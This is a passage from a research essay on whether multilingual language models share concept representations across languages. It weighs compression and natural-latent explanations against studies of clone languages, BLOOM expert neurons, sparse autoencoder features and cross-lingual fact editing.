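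For two equal clones of English, this value was effectively zero, at −2.6% in a model with 360 million parameters and −1.5% in one with 7 billion. A linear map largely aligned the two sets of token vectors, but without the map, matching tokens didn't have similar vectors. The clones' representations could therefore be aligned but didn't share features in the strict sense, which shows that a network can learn the same structure twice. Real languages did little better, with values for English and Arabic of 0.9% in the smaller model and 5.9% in the larger one.

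Facts about invented names are a demanding test of whether a model shares concepts between clones. A model could use one "bicycle" feature for both clones and still fail to connect a company's name to its cloned form, because the name is rare and the two forms look completely different. Failure to transfer a fact is therefore weaker evidence of separate concepts than it first appears.

Gaber and colleagues also found that a merged starting point was less stable than Howe and Wingate's results suggest. The value of a foreign exposure was 78.6% when matching tokens only started with identical vectors, compared with nearly 100% when the vectors were forced to stay identical. Partial links also had a threshold, with a value of 8.6% when 20% of each pair of vectors was tied together and 82.7% when half was tied.

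A few shared tokens seem to be enough for a model to transfer grammar between languages. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) trained models on one language and then on another, with evidence for a grammatical rule only in the first. The models hardly applied the rule in the second language when the vocabularies were entirely separate, but about 1,000 shared tokens restored the full effect late in training. Schäfer and colleagues also found that sharing a small proportion of tokens noticeably improved the predictions of models trained on equal amounts of a language and its exact copy. However, Gaber and colleagues found that partial vocabulary overlap did not help models transfer facts between English and Arabic.

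The shared tokens also have to mean the same thing. When Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word with an English translation but kept the Arabic word order and grammar, the value of a foreign exposure rose from 0.9% to 12.6%. It was only 3.0% when they shuffled the dictionary randomly, and −0.3% when they spelled Arabic in Latin letters.

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 2 million parameters on facts about people's births and deaths, written in two artificial languages. Their explanation, which relies on neither scarcity nor natural latents, is that a model keeps languages separate if it learns to distinguish them before it learns the facts. This is more likely when the language is easy to recognise and when knowing which language a text is in helps predict the answer, as when Spanish texts mention more Spanish cities.

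Transfer of facts between the languages improved when each city and year appeared equally often in both, even though no additional fact appeared in both. It also improved when the model read individual characters, which made the languages harder to recognise. Models that later failed to transfer facts went through an early phase in which they grouped examples by language more than by meaning.

Every token reveals which clone it belongs to. This doesn't help the model predict the content, but it does help it predict which clone's vocabulary the next token will come from. That information amounts to 1 bit per passage type in a 50/50 split and only 0.47 bits in a 90/10 split, so Blum and colleagues' idea may explain why imbalance increases sharing. But it doesn't explain the effect of adding languages, because ten equal clones shared more than two did, even though the information rises to 3.3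 bits.

The clones' failure to merge counts more against the assumptions the two accounts share than against either account alone. If explicit representation, linearity and a single copy all hold with a probability of 0.73, as in the earlier example, then under the natural-latent account balanced clones fail to merge with a probability of about 0.27. If that probability is 0.2 under the scarcity version, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.4. Both accounts explain the failures much less well than the view that sharing depends on where training starts and which links the data provide.

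### English at 20% to 90% of the data

Real languages look much less separate in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. The researchers trained four 12-layer models, each with about 178 million parameters, on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, and the other four languages split the rest equally. At 90% English, each other language had 2.5% of the 3.55 billion tokens, or about 89 million.

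They then trained cross-layer transcoders on equal amounts of activation data from each language and gave every feature an entropy score:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

Here p₁ to p₅ are the proportions of the feature's active passages in each language. A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1. The researchers averaged the scores for each layer, giving more weight to features that are active more often.

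In all four mixtures, the average was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. A fifth model, trained on equal amounts of the four other languages and no English, had the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. A model can therefore develop features that respond to several languages without a dominant language in its training data. The paper attributes the sharing in the middle layers to the architecture, although all five models were also trained on overlapping kinds of text with a common vocabulary.

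The pattern was missing in the 4-layer models, where every layer had a similar score. The paper suggests that the pattern appears only above a minimum model size. But the models differed in training data as well as depth, since the 4-layer models were trained on translated children's stories and the 12-layer models on web text. The small models may still have had shared features, because similar scores across layers show only that these features weren't concentrated in the middle layers.

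The score would fall sharply if the languages had entirely separate features, but it's insensitive to smaller changes, so it could miss a moderate effect of balance. If a feature goes from equal activity in all five languages to 30% English and 17.5% for each of the others, its score drops only from 1 to 0.98. Even a feature with 60% of its active passages in English and 10% in each other language scores 0.76. The average could also stay the same if some concepts separated while others merged, and very common features, which may respond to things like punctuation, influence it most because of the weighting. The score doesn't measure whether a feature has the same meaning in each language.

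Data balance does seem to affect individual concepts. When the researchers asked for the opposite of "men", a group of features related to men and women was missing for Arabic in the model trained on 90% English text, but appeared in the model trained on 50%. Adding those features to the first model's activations restored the correct Arabic answer. So a language with very little text may fail to connect to a concept that the others share, whereas the scarcity version predicts that small languages merge into larger ones. Under the natural-latent account, the features could be missing because the model learned Arabic poorly, a case for which the account makes no firm prediction.

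The paper also reports that the overlap between English-specific features and those specific to other languages rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English increased. This overlap is hard to interpret, because a feature counts as specific to a language only if at least half of the passages that activate it are in that language. Two languages can both meet this condition for the same feature only if each accounts for exactly half of those passages.

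The stable middle layers don't favour either account. No non-English language exceeded 20% of the tokens in the four mixtures with English. That is below the 25% needed to justify a separate copy in the earlier example, so the scarcity version would also predict little change.

The result is compatible with the clone failures for at least two reasons. First, the five languages shared a vocabulary, which gave the models ready-made links such as numerals, names and punctuation, and English, French and German also share many word fragments. Second, the measurements differ, because a feature can be active in several languages even if text in one language does little to improve predictions in another. In Schäfer and colleagues' balanced models with separate vocabularies, matching tokens had an average similarity of 0.88 in the fourth layer, both for the two clones and for English and French. Yet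 in both cases the model predicted each language worse than a monolingual model trained on that language's half of the text.

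## Which concepts should be shared

A model could share "earthquake" between its languages and still keep separate copies of "uncle". Both accounts predict which concepts a model should share most readily, so comparing concepts within one model could test the accounts even if no one has shown that the model has spare capacity.

### Ranking concepts by the room they save

In the scarcity version of the compression account, a separate copy of a concept pays for itself only if p × g > m. To compare concepts, we need to split up g and m. Let f be the fraction of a language's tokens for which the concept matters, and s the amount by which a separate copy improves each of those predictions. Let k be the number of parameters the copy needs, and v the value of one parameter used elsewhere. Then g = f × s and m = k × v, so a separate copy pays only if

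p × f × s > k × v.

If L languages need a concept that takes k parameters to represent, replacing L separate copies with one shared copy saves (L − 1) × k parameters. Sharing therefore saves the most parameters for concepts that many languages need and that take many parameters to represent.

A concept has to come up fairly often to be worth storing at all, but beyond that point a higher frequency favours separate copies, because small differences in usage add up. For example, suppose that in a language with 10% of the training tokens, the plural matters for one token in ten and a separate copy improves each of those predictions by 0.001, while "earthquake" matters for one token in 100,000 and a separate copy improves each of those predictions by 0.05. Averaged over all training tokens, the gain from a separate copy is 0.00001 for the plural and 0.00000005 for "earthquake". If using the parameters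 for either copy elsewhere would give an average gain of 0.000001, the model should keep a separate plural but share "earthquake", even though the languages differ more in how they use "earthquake".

This ranking applies only to the scarcity version, since the pooling and simplicity versions favour different concepts.

### Ranking concepts by redundancy

In the natural-latent account, a concept's rank depends on how much texts in different languages reveal about the same variable. They can reveal less if a passage is misleading or if the languages draw the concept's boundaries in different places.

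Suppose a yes-or-no concept, such as whether an earthquake was strong, applies half of the time, and each passage misleads the reader about it 5% of the time. If English and Spanish mean the same thing by "strong", one passage in each language share 0.55 bits of information, as in the earlier example. If the languages disagree about what counts as strong in 10% of cases, the passages conflict 17.6% of the time and share only 0.33 bits. Extra passages correct for the misleading ones but not for the disagreement between the languages. With enough passages in each language, the shared information approaches 1 bit if the languages agree and only 0.53 bits if they don't.

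Frequency doesn't enter this ranking directly. The two accounts' rankings still overlap, because both depend on how closely languages agree on a concept's boundaries. In the compression account, a separate copy gains more (s is larger) when languages use the concept differently.

### Seven examples

The table applies both rankings to seven concepts. The entries are rough judgements, not measurements.

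| Concept | Scarcity version | Natural-latent account |
|---|---|---|
| Number (singular or plural) | Much room to save, but common enough for small differences to justify separate copies | High: several words in a sentence often reveal it, and languages that mark it mostly agree |
| Tense | As for number, with larger differences in usage | Medium: dates and adverbs also reveal the time, but languages divide time differently |
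| Grammatical gender | Worth sharing the agreement rules, but not a list of genders that differ | Low between languages that assign genders differently |
| Kinship | Some room to save, though a few distinctions generate many terms | High for "mother", lower for "uncle", which some languages split |
| "Earthquake" | High: too rare for a separate copy to pay | High: obvious from texts in any language |
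| A culture-bound term, such as "Sabbath" | Low: few languages need it often | Low: few texts in other languages reveal it |
| A fact found in only one language's Wikipedia | None: there is no second copy to remove | None: texts in other languages don't reveal it |

The rankings agree on "earthquake" and on the last two rows. They differ most on gender and on very common grammatical concepts.

A model has to know the gender of each noun and make articles and adjectives match it, and these two tasks need separate treatment. Noun genders are regular within a language but often differ between French and German, as the earlier example of "table" showed. Ignoring German's third gender for simplicity, suppose 20% of nouns refer to people and have the same gender in both languages, while the rest match half the time by chance. The genders then match 60% of the time, and knowing one gives only about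 0.03 bits of information about the other.

French and Spanish inherited most of their genders from Latin, so on the natural-latent account they should share gender much more than French and German do. French and German could still share the rules for making words agree in gender, which is why the gender features in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* seemed to fit the compression account better. But "mother" is feminine in both French and German because mothers are female, so a clean test would use only nouns for objects.

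### Do word meanings match across languages?

The natural-latent ranking depends on how much languages agree on a concept's boundaries, and studies of human language have measured something close to this. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages from 10 families, using word vectors learned separately from each language's Wikipedia. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors.

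The match between "Tuesday" and Danish "tirsdag" was measured by translating the 100 English words closest to "Tuesday" into Danish, then correlating the English words' similarity to "Tuesday" with their translations' similarity to "tirsdag". The same was done starting from Danish, and the two correlations were averaged. "Tuesday" and "tirsdag" match well because both are close to the other weekdays. "Beautiful" and French "beau" match poorly. "Beau" is close to the words for brother and father, probably because "beau-frère" means brother-in-law.

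Alignment varied widely across the 21 domains of meaning. It was highest for quantity, time and kinship, and lowest for the house, basic actions and technology, and motion. Number words, time words and common kinship terms had alignments between 0.49 and 0.84, compared with 0.37 for "dog", 0.28 for "water" and 0.12 for "branch". Two sets of English vectors trained on different texts had an average alignment of 0.53, so the 0.37 for "dog" is a fairly good match.

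Thompson and colleagues found no significant relation between alignment and how concrete a word is. They attribute the high alignment of kinship and number words to the internal structure of those domains. Gender and generation organise most close kinship terms, and counting fixes the relation between "five" and "ten" in every language that counts in tens. Alignment was also higher between languages whose speakers have similar cultures, even after allowing for geography and the languages' history.

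The best-aligned concepts include human inventions such as the twelve-month calendar. This counts against the view that languages agree most about natural objects, but it is consistent with the natural-latent theorem, which only requires texts in both languages to reveal the shared variable, whether or not it comes from nature. The ranking also fits the compression account, because a system built from a few distinctions takes little capacity to represent, and a second copy adds little when usage agrees closely. The human data therefore support the prediction that kinship should be easy to share, but they don't favour either explanation for it.

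The measure is also noisy. It correlated at only 0.33 with bilingual people's ratings of how similar Dutch and English translations are, though the correlation rose to 0.60 for averages over domains. A later study, *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis et al., 2023), used Wikipedia articles in 35 languages and English-test essays by 38,500 native speakers of those languages. It found that concrete meanings vary less between languages than abstract ones, and that meanings vary less within a domain than between domains. Both studies found that cultural distance matters, but their results on concreteness conflict, so concreteness isn't yet a safe way to predict which concepts languages share.

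*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* ranks concepts in a similar way, using vectors from inside a model. Mathewson (2026) took 101 basic concepts in 135 languages and measured how similar each concept's vectors were across languages in the encoder of NLLB-200, a translation model with 600 million parameters. After a correction for directions common to all the vectors, nouns for people scored 0.77 on average, natural phenomena 0.72, and pronouns and pointing words such as "this" 0.45. Mathewson put each word into an English sentence about seeing something near a river, which suits nouns better than pronouns, but the ranking was much the same for words on their own (correlation 0.87).

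Natural phenomena align better across languages here than most natural kinds do in the human study. The model may pick up agreement that word vectors miss, or training on translation may push its vectors together. Language models don't have that pressure unless their training text contains many translations.

Loanwords such as "coffee", "radio" and "internet" scored 0.89 before the correction, and Mathewson attributes this to their similar spelling. A culture-bound term that other languages have borrowed could therefore have a shared feature even though it ranks low on both accounts. Its spelling would link the languages without the model needing to save room or recover a common variable from the surrounding text.

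Sharing could also change the concepts themselves. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares English representations in models with the same amount of English training, including bilingual models trained for equally long on a second language. Its test concepts include kinship, religion and food, which differ across cultures. According to its title, bilingual training affects a model's English in ways that depend on the other language. This could happen because a shared feature has to represent a concept that the two languages use differently, or because learning the second language leaves less capacity for English.

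### Facts stored in one language

A model can give the same correct answer in two languages because it learned the fact separately in each, so matching answers don't show that the fact is shared. *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues, 2024) tests for sharing by changing a model's parameters so that it gives a false answer in one language, then checking whether the same false answer appears in the others. If the model stores the fact once, the change should carry over.

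The experiments used about 35,000 facts in 13 languages and several models with 7 billion parameters, and edited 500 facts that the model knew in each language. In BLOOM-7B, a fact known in one language was also known in a language with a different script 36% of the time on average, but an edit carried over only 8.4% of the time. Sharing was much more common between languages with the same script. In Mistral-7B, the averages for such pairs were 54.7% for known facts and 37.6% for edits. Most of the models' agreement across scripts therefore seems to come from separate copies of the facts, although the edits targeted the middle layers and could have missed links elsewhere.

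Edits also generally carried over more often when a relation had few possible answers, such as a continent or a musical instrument, though sports and religion were exceptions. They carried over less often for authors, film directors and cities. This could fit the natural-latent account, because texts in every language contain a lot of information about continents. It could also fit a version of the compression account in which facts reuse whatever features the languages already share. Chance may also explain some of the difference. If an edit disrupts a model and leaves it guessing among seven continents, it will sometimes give the edit's false answer, which is far less likely with thousands of directors. Years of birth and death also carried over well, perhaps because most languages can write them in the same digits.

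A fact that appears in only one language is a harder test. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) wrote 384 questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, such as who usually dubs Brad Pitt's characters into German. They then translated each question into the other 11 languages. Their transfer score measures how often a model answers correctly across the 12 languages, counting only questions it answers correctly in the original language.

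Gemini 2.0 Pro had a transfer score of 65.0%, and four open models with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters scored between 17% and 40%. The original language seems to count as one of the twelve, so a model that transferred nothing would still score about 8%, and Gemini's 65% would correspond to about 62% across the other eleven languages. All eight models date from early 2025 or before.

Since both rankings put such facts at the bottom, 62% looks surprisingly high. It is also far above the transfer between English and Arabic that Gaber and colleagues found for invented facts, though they used a different measure and much smaller models, so a direct comparison is unsafe. One explanation is that the model shares the parts of a fact across languages, and that this is enough to transfer the whole fact. If it recognises "Brad Pitt" and "dubs" in every language, it may be able to answer a question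 in Hindi using what it learned from German text. Goldman and colleagues also mention that a model could translate the question internally. Or the model may have seen the fact in another language, since a web page can mention it even if that language has no Wikipedia article on it.

Transfer depended heavily on script, ranging from 23.5% for Portuguese facts in Japanese to 100% for German facts in Indonesian, which also uses the Latin alphabet. Naming the original language and giving the article's title raised the share of questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly in both languages from 34.5% to 47.4%, while supplying the passage in its original language raised it to 94.3%. The model could evidently use a passage in one language to answer in another, so its main difficulty was retrieving the fact. This supports the earlier point that failing to transfer a fact is weak evidence of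 separate concepts.

In the Qwen 2.5 series, the transfer score rose quickly with model size up to 14 billion parameters, then by only about 7 percentage points over the next fivefold increase. Larger models recalled many more facts, but only a slightly higher proportion of those facts transferred across languages. A simple argument from scarce capacity would predict less transfer in larger models, though it doesn't really apply to facts needed in only one language.

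### Shared grammar in bilingual models

Grammar is a better comparison in one respect, because researchers can choose constructions that two languages both have. In *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained 16 models with 124 million parameters each on English and either Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek. Each model was trained on only one language for the first half of training, then on either an equal mix of both or only the new language. The researchers controlled the amount of text in each language, because earlier models had been trained on less Polish and Greek.

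The researchers tested the models with structural priming, a method psychologists also use on people. English speakers can say "the cook shows a hat to the boxer" or "the cook shows the boxer a hat". If a Dutch sentence with the first construction makes the model assign a higher probability to the first English version, the model must carry some information about the construction from Dutch to English. They measured the probability of one version as a share of the two versions' total probability, and compared this share after matching and non-matching sentences.

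With mixed training, a sentence in the other language made an English sentence with the same structure more likely in every test. Priming from English into the other language was less reliable, whichever language came first in training. The effect was weaker for Polish and Greek than for Dutch and Spanish. Polish and Greek have freer word order, and Greek also marks the passive on the verb itself and shares almost no tokens with English.

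Both accounts can explain the weaker effect. A Greek passive differs more from an English one, so under compression the model gains more from keeping a separate copy. Under the natural-latent account, the variable is also less consistent across the two languages' texts. However, "shows a hat to the boxer" and "shows the boxer a hat" describe almost the same event, so sharing the choice between them suggests that the model reuses grammatical machinery, which fits compression slightly better. Priming could begin as early as 600 steps after the second language was introduced, or after about 4.9 million tokens of it. This speed suggests that the new language connects to existing features, as expected from the earlier argument about reuse.

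Arnett and colleagues suggest that larger models might share more between dissimilar languages because they wouldn't reach their capacity limits as easily. The scarcity version predicts the opposite. Their data can't show which is right, because all 16 models are the same size and priming measures the models' output, not whether the languages use the same direction.

### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have scored the same concepts separately for redundancy and for the model capacity they take up, so the difference between the two rankings remains untested. Existing results mostly involve concepts that score well or badly on both.

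Word frequency makes the two accounts' rankings hard to separate. A common word gives a model more passages from which to learn a concept, so the concept's redundancy will look higher. Common words are also usually short, so the model has fewer fragments to assemble and the concept will appear to require less processing. The model probably also has better vectors for common words in every language, which raises any measure of similarity.

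In Mathewson's results, basic nouns matched better across languages than other concrete nouns such as "hammer" and "basket", but they also averaged fewer tokens per word (1.73, against 2.21 for the other nouns). That difference accounted for the advantage. Without the check on token counts, the result might have looked like evidence that basic concepts are natural latents, or equally like evidence against scarcity, which predicts that rare concepts merge more readily.

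Even a strong correlation could be misleading. If frequency correlates at 0.7 with redundancy and 0.6 with sharing, redundancy would correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 with sharing even if it had no effect of its own. The same applies to how little model capacity a concept requires. Statistical controls would help, but they work badly if every frequent concept in the sample is redundant and requires little capacity.

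A better test would start by matching concepts for frequency, number of tokens and spelling. Researchers could measure a concept's redundancy in each language by hiding it in one half of a document and testing how well the other half predicts it. They could measure the capacity it requires by finding the smallest network that learns to use it to a fixed accuracy. Concepts that score high on one measure and low on the other would help distinguish the two accounts. Gender agreement in French and German, tested on nouns for objects, may require a lot of capacity but reveal no common variable. A simple distinction that every text makes obvious, but that the two languages use slightly differently, would require little capacity and be highly redundant. A model that shared the gender rules but separated the simple distinction by language would support the compression account. The opposite pattern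 would support the natural-latent account.

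## Same direction or only the same neurons

Two languages can use the same neurons for a concept without representing it in the same way. In a layer with two neurons, for example, "plural" could have the direction (1, 1) in English and (1, −1) in French. Both neurons would respond to plurals in both languages, so counting neurons would give an overlap of 100%. But the directions are at right angles, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. A later part of the network that detects plurals along the English direction would not detect French ones.

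A stricter count, which includes a neuron only when its activity rises with the concept, reveals part of the difference. The second neuron becomes more active for English plurals and less active for French ones, so under this count English has two plural neurons, French has one, and they share one.

### What each account predicts about directions

Under the compression account, a shared direction helps if parameters are scarce, because one set of weights can then detect plurals in every language. If only dimensions are scarce, merging helps little, because a model can pack separate copies in superposition with little interference. The account therefore allows either a single merged direction or separate directions that use many of the same neurons.

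Even a shortage of parameters needn't make the directions match in every layer. If the English and French directions are at right angles, a neuron in the next layer can have weights that point midway between them. It will then respond to plurals in either language at 1/√2, or 71%, of the strength it would have if its weights matched that language's direction exactly, and later layers can treat the two languages alike. With 23 perpendicular copies, the response falls to 1/√23, or 21%, and interference from other features could easily mask it. So the scarcity version predicts shared directions most firmly for concepts that many languages express, and only after the first few layers.

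The natural-latent account predicts one direction for all languages only if we also assume that the model represents the feature linearly and keeps a single copy of it. Perpendicular directions for different languages on the same neurons would contradict the single-copy assumption.

Since both accounts can explain a shared direction, the experiments below are more useful for establishing how much sharing there is to explain.

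### Expert neurons in BLOOM

Riemenschneider and Frank measured neuron overlap. For each of 200 concepts, they collected between 100 and 1,000 English Wikipedia sentences that contained it and 1,000 that didn't, and machine-translated them into the other languages. They then ranked the sentences by how strongly each activated a given neuron.

A neuron's score for a concept is its average precision. This is the average of the proportions found at each sentence in the ranking that contains the concept, where the proportion is the share of sentences up to and including that one that contain it. If there are three such sentences and they rank first, second and fifth, the score is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.87. A neuron that ranks every sentence containing the concept above the rest scores 1.

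The 500 highest-scoring neurons are the "expert neurons" for that concept in that language. By the end of BLOOM-560M's training, two languages shared on average about 83 of their 500 experts, or a sixth. The model has 24 layers with 4,096 of these neurons each, or 98,304 in total. Two random sets of 500 would share about 2.5 neurons (500 × 500 / 98,304), so the measured overlap is about 33 times the overlap expected by chance.

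Random sets are too easy a baseline, though, because some layers contain more experts than others and some neurons may score well for many concepts. If all the experts came from the same 3,000 neurons, about 3% of the total, chance alone would produce an overlap of one sixth. A fairer baseline would compare unrelated concepts, such as the Spanish experts for "joy" and the Chinese experts for "earthquake". The sentences are also translations of one another, so a neuron that responds to digits could be an expert on "percent" in every language.

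We can also infer very little about directions from the overlap. If each language's direction has equal weights on its own 500 experts and zero elsewhere, an overlap of one sixth gives a cosine of 0.17, or an angle of about 80 degrees. If instead both languages use exactly the same direction, spread evenly over 3,000 neurons, and noise in the scores decides which ones reach the top 500, the expected overlap is also one sixth.

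The location of the overlap is more informative. The early layers contain many experts, but languages share few of them, probably because neurons there respond to particular word fragments. Most of the overlap is in layers 10 to 17, where we would expect shared concepts if the model needs a few layers to merge its languages. Riemenschneider and Frank found the same pattern in BLOOM-7B1, using 100 of the concepts.

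### Compression or better learning?

Agreement between languages grew mostly between steps 1,000 and 100,000 of training and hardly changed over the next 300,000 steps. Riemenschneider and Frank read this growth as a sign of compression.

Ordinary learning could produce the same rise. Before a model has learned a concept well, its scores are noisy, and noise lowers correlations. Suppose the underlying scores in two languages correlate at 0.6 throughout training, but only 30% of the variation in each language's measured scores reflects the underlying scores early on, compared with 90% later. The measured correlation would then rise from 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 to 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 without any merging.

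A steering experiment is harder to explain this way. The researchers took the 500 experts for a concept in Spanish and fixed each one at its median value for Spanish sentences containing the concept. They then had BLOOM-560M generate text from only a start-of-text marker. With the "earthquake" experts fixed, the model wrote in Spanish about tremors and volcanoes at step 10,000, and in English about earthquakes in Japan at step 400,000. Across all 200 concepts, the output changed from mainly Spanish to mainly English. The early experts seem to have carried both the concept and the language, while the later ones still carried the concept but much less of the language.

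This suggests a real change in what the neurons represent. It doesn't show that limited capacity caused the change, because the pooling and simplicity versions and the natural-latent account predict it too.

It may also overstate the sharing. English was the most common language in BLOOM's training text, so the model probably writes English when nothing specifies a language. Experts derived from Swahili never produced much Swahili during training. More likely, the model was never good enough at Swahili to write it unprompted, but the same reasoning would imply that these experts were free of language-specific information from the beginning. The researchers also activated all 500 Spanish experts at once, although about five sixths of them weren't experts in any one other language. Activating the shared and unshared neurons separately would show which group was responsible.

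Their other evidence for compression is that the language of a text became harder to identify from the model's activations. At step 1,000, a linear classifier identified the language well at every layer. By step 400,000, its accuracy was only 57% in the first layer, rose in the next layers, and dipped again in the middle ones. But a model can share a concept across languages and still represent which language the text is in. In the toy layer where the directions for "small" and the language are at right angles, both can be read perfectly.

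### Shared directions for grammar

Brinkmann and colleagues looked for directions by training sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. More than 90% of Llama's training text was English, whereas Aya was designed for 23 languages. The researchers trained a linear probe for each grammatical concept in each language, such as past tense in Turkish. They then estimated how much each autoencoder dictionary entry affected the probe's answer by multiplying the change in the entry's strength by the probe's sensitivity to that entry.

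For each probe, they kept the 32 most influential entries. They measured the overlap between two languages by dividing the number of entries on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap reached 50% for some concepts, which means the two lists shared about 21 of their 32 entries. One entry was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. The one-sixth overlap in BLOOM is only 9% on this measure, though the two studies used different models and concepts.

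*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* also measures the overlap between different concepts, which is a more realistic baseline than chance. The multilingual entries for two grammatical concepts overlapped by 13.9% on average, but those for masculine and singular overlapped by 40.6%. Many languages express gender and number in the same word ending, so some entries may respond to these endings in general.

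In the removal test described earlier, a feature counted as multilingual if it was on the list for at least two languages. Removing all of these features lowered the probes' average accuracy for Llama to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter lowered it almost as much, to 64%, so a small group of very multilingual features accounts for most of the effect. However, some loss of accuracy was inevitable because the researchers had chosen the features for their influence on the same probes.

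Brinkmann and colleagues tested how changing one entry affects what the model writes when it translates between English, French, German and Turkish. They chose one entry each for number, gender and tense, and set it to a multiple of its highest normal strength. They used 64 examples for each setting, leaving out gender for Turkish, which doesn't mark it. Changing one entry was often enough to turn a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, for example, and it rarely altered the other grammatical concepts. But for some concepts one entry often wasn't enough, the strength had to be adjusted for each concept and language, and some interventions produced nonsense. Even so, one direction changed the grammar of several languages, which is much better evidence of a shared feature than neuron overlap.

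Overlap was similar in Llama and Aya for most concepts, despite their different mixtures of languages. Both accounts can explain this similarity and the stable middle layers in the models trained on 20% to 90% English.

### Signs that sharing is only partial

Other studies find features that are specific to a single language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) locates most of these in the middle to late layers. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) compares the 20 features most useful for a classification task in different languages and finds only partial overlap.

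A feature can also be shared by some languages and work poorly in others. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) compared 300 English sentences with Russian paraphrases in Gemma-3-27B. The overlap in active features peaked at 0.57, compared with an average of 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Karne then selected features that were active for the same content in both languages and had labels describing that content. The next test was whether these features were also active for the Serbian translation.

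In the deepest layer tested, these features were inactive for 30.1% of the Serbian versions, but for only 15.4% of the original Russian sentences and 7.3% of the English paraphrases. They were inactive more often when the Serbian was in Cyrillic (34.6%) than in the Latin alphabet (25.6%), although the words were the same. Karne suggests that the features fail more often on forms with less training text, since Serbian makes up only about 0.2% of web text. If so, the rarest language is the least well connected to the shared features, whereas under the scarcity version, small languages should merge most readily. But the selection of features favoured English and Russian. Choosing features that are active in English and Serbian, then testing them in Russian, would show how much of the gap comes from the selection.

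In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang studied five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters as they solved the same maths problems in six languages. At each position, a sparse autoencoder described the model's state with 128 active features. Gemma-3-4B shared 87–96% of these between languages, depending on the layer, while Llama-3.2-3B shared only 4–6%. A difference this large between models of similar size is unlikely to come from capacity alone.

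Gemma's figure is less impressive than it looks, because Gemma shared about 90% of its features even between different problems, so many of them must be active in almost any maths solution. Across the models, the most consistently shared features responded to things like the punctuation at the end of a sentence or the phrase that introduces the answer.

Bogdanov and Huang swapped the strengths of the shared features between languages to test whether they were interchangeable. In Gemma, the swap changed the most likely next token in 18–63% of cases, depending on the layer. In Llama, it did so in only 9–18% of cases, but there were just five to eight features to swap. So a feature can be active in both languages at strengths that aren't equivalent.

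Some of the disruption may have nothing to do with language. Each model wrote its own solution in each language, and the researchers matched positions by counting back from the end, so matched positions could fall at different steps of the reasoning. They had only one solution per problem in each language, so we can't tell how much swapping between two English solutions would have disrupted the model.

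*Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Basirat, 2025) goes furthest in arguing that some models keep languages separate. It borrows its terms from research on bilingual people, in which a "coordinate" learner keeps two languages in separate systems and a "compound" learner uses one system for both. Basirat examined 1,000 matching sentences in each of 21 languages. In BLOOM-1.7B and mGPT, which predict the next token, the activations carried more information about the language in deeper layers, and parts of speech formed clusters within each language. Basirat concludes that these models are mainly coordinate learners, while mBERT and XLM-R, which fill in missing words, combine both strategies in their middle layers.

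Basirat's result for BLOOM seems to contradict the dip in language information that Riemenschneider and Frank found in a smaller BLOOM model. The classifiers may explain the difference. Riemenschneider and Frank trained a linear classifier on 80 examples per language, whereas Basirat trained a small neural network on thousands of examples. The neural network is more powerful and could have found information that the linear classifier missed.

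Separate clusters don't rule out shared directions either. In the earlier two-neuron code with a shared earthquake direction, English and Spanish texts occupy entirely separate regions, but an earthquake shifts the activations the same way in both. Basirat also counted the neurons whose contribution to predictions differed significantly between languages. With about 20,000 tokens per language, even a difference of 0.03 standard deviations is significant at the 1% level he used, so a high count could consist mostly of neurons that differ only slightly.

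### How an autoencoder can create or hide sharing

Most of the evidence for shared directions depends on a dictionary whose size the researchers choose. They usually set it as a multiple of the number of neurons, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes. Brinkmann and colleagues used a multiple of eight, and Bogdanov and Huang used four.

A small dictionary can create sharing. Suppose the model has separate English and French directions for "plural" with a cosine of c. If the dictionary has only one entry for both, and plurals are equally common in the two languages, the best choice is the direction midway between them. The squared error as a fraction of the feature's squared strength is then

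(1 − c) / 2.

If c is 0.8, the error is only 10%. The autoencoder finds one shared feature, although the model has two directions 37 degrees apart. A second entry would remove the error, but training will favour it only if the entry isn't more useful for another concept. The compression account describes the same trade-off in the language model, so apparent compression by the model could be compression by the autoencoder.

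A large dictionary can hide a direction that two languages share. Suppose the model has one direction for "plural" and one for each language, all perpendicular to each other. A French plural activates "plural" and "French" with a strength of 1 each, so the penalty on total strength is 2. A single entry for "French plural", pointing midway between the two directions, can represent the same activation with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. If the dictionary has enough entries, training will favour separate ones for French plurals and English plurals. A researcher who checks whether the same entries are active in both languages would find no overlap, but the two entries' directions would have a cosine of 0.5 because both contain the shared "plural" direction.

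The training text matters as well. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 250 million tokens of mostly English text. When they replaced Llama's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, 93% of the layer's contribution to prediction survived in English and French, 85% in Turkish and 81% in Chinese. Features specific to Chinese are therefore more likely to be missing from the dictionary, which would make the remaining features look more multilingual. As *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out, manipulating an autoencoder's features cannot change the part of the activation that it fails to reconstruct.

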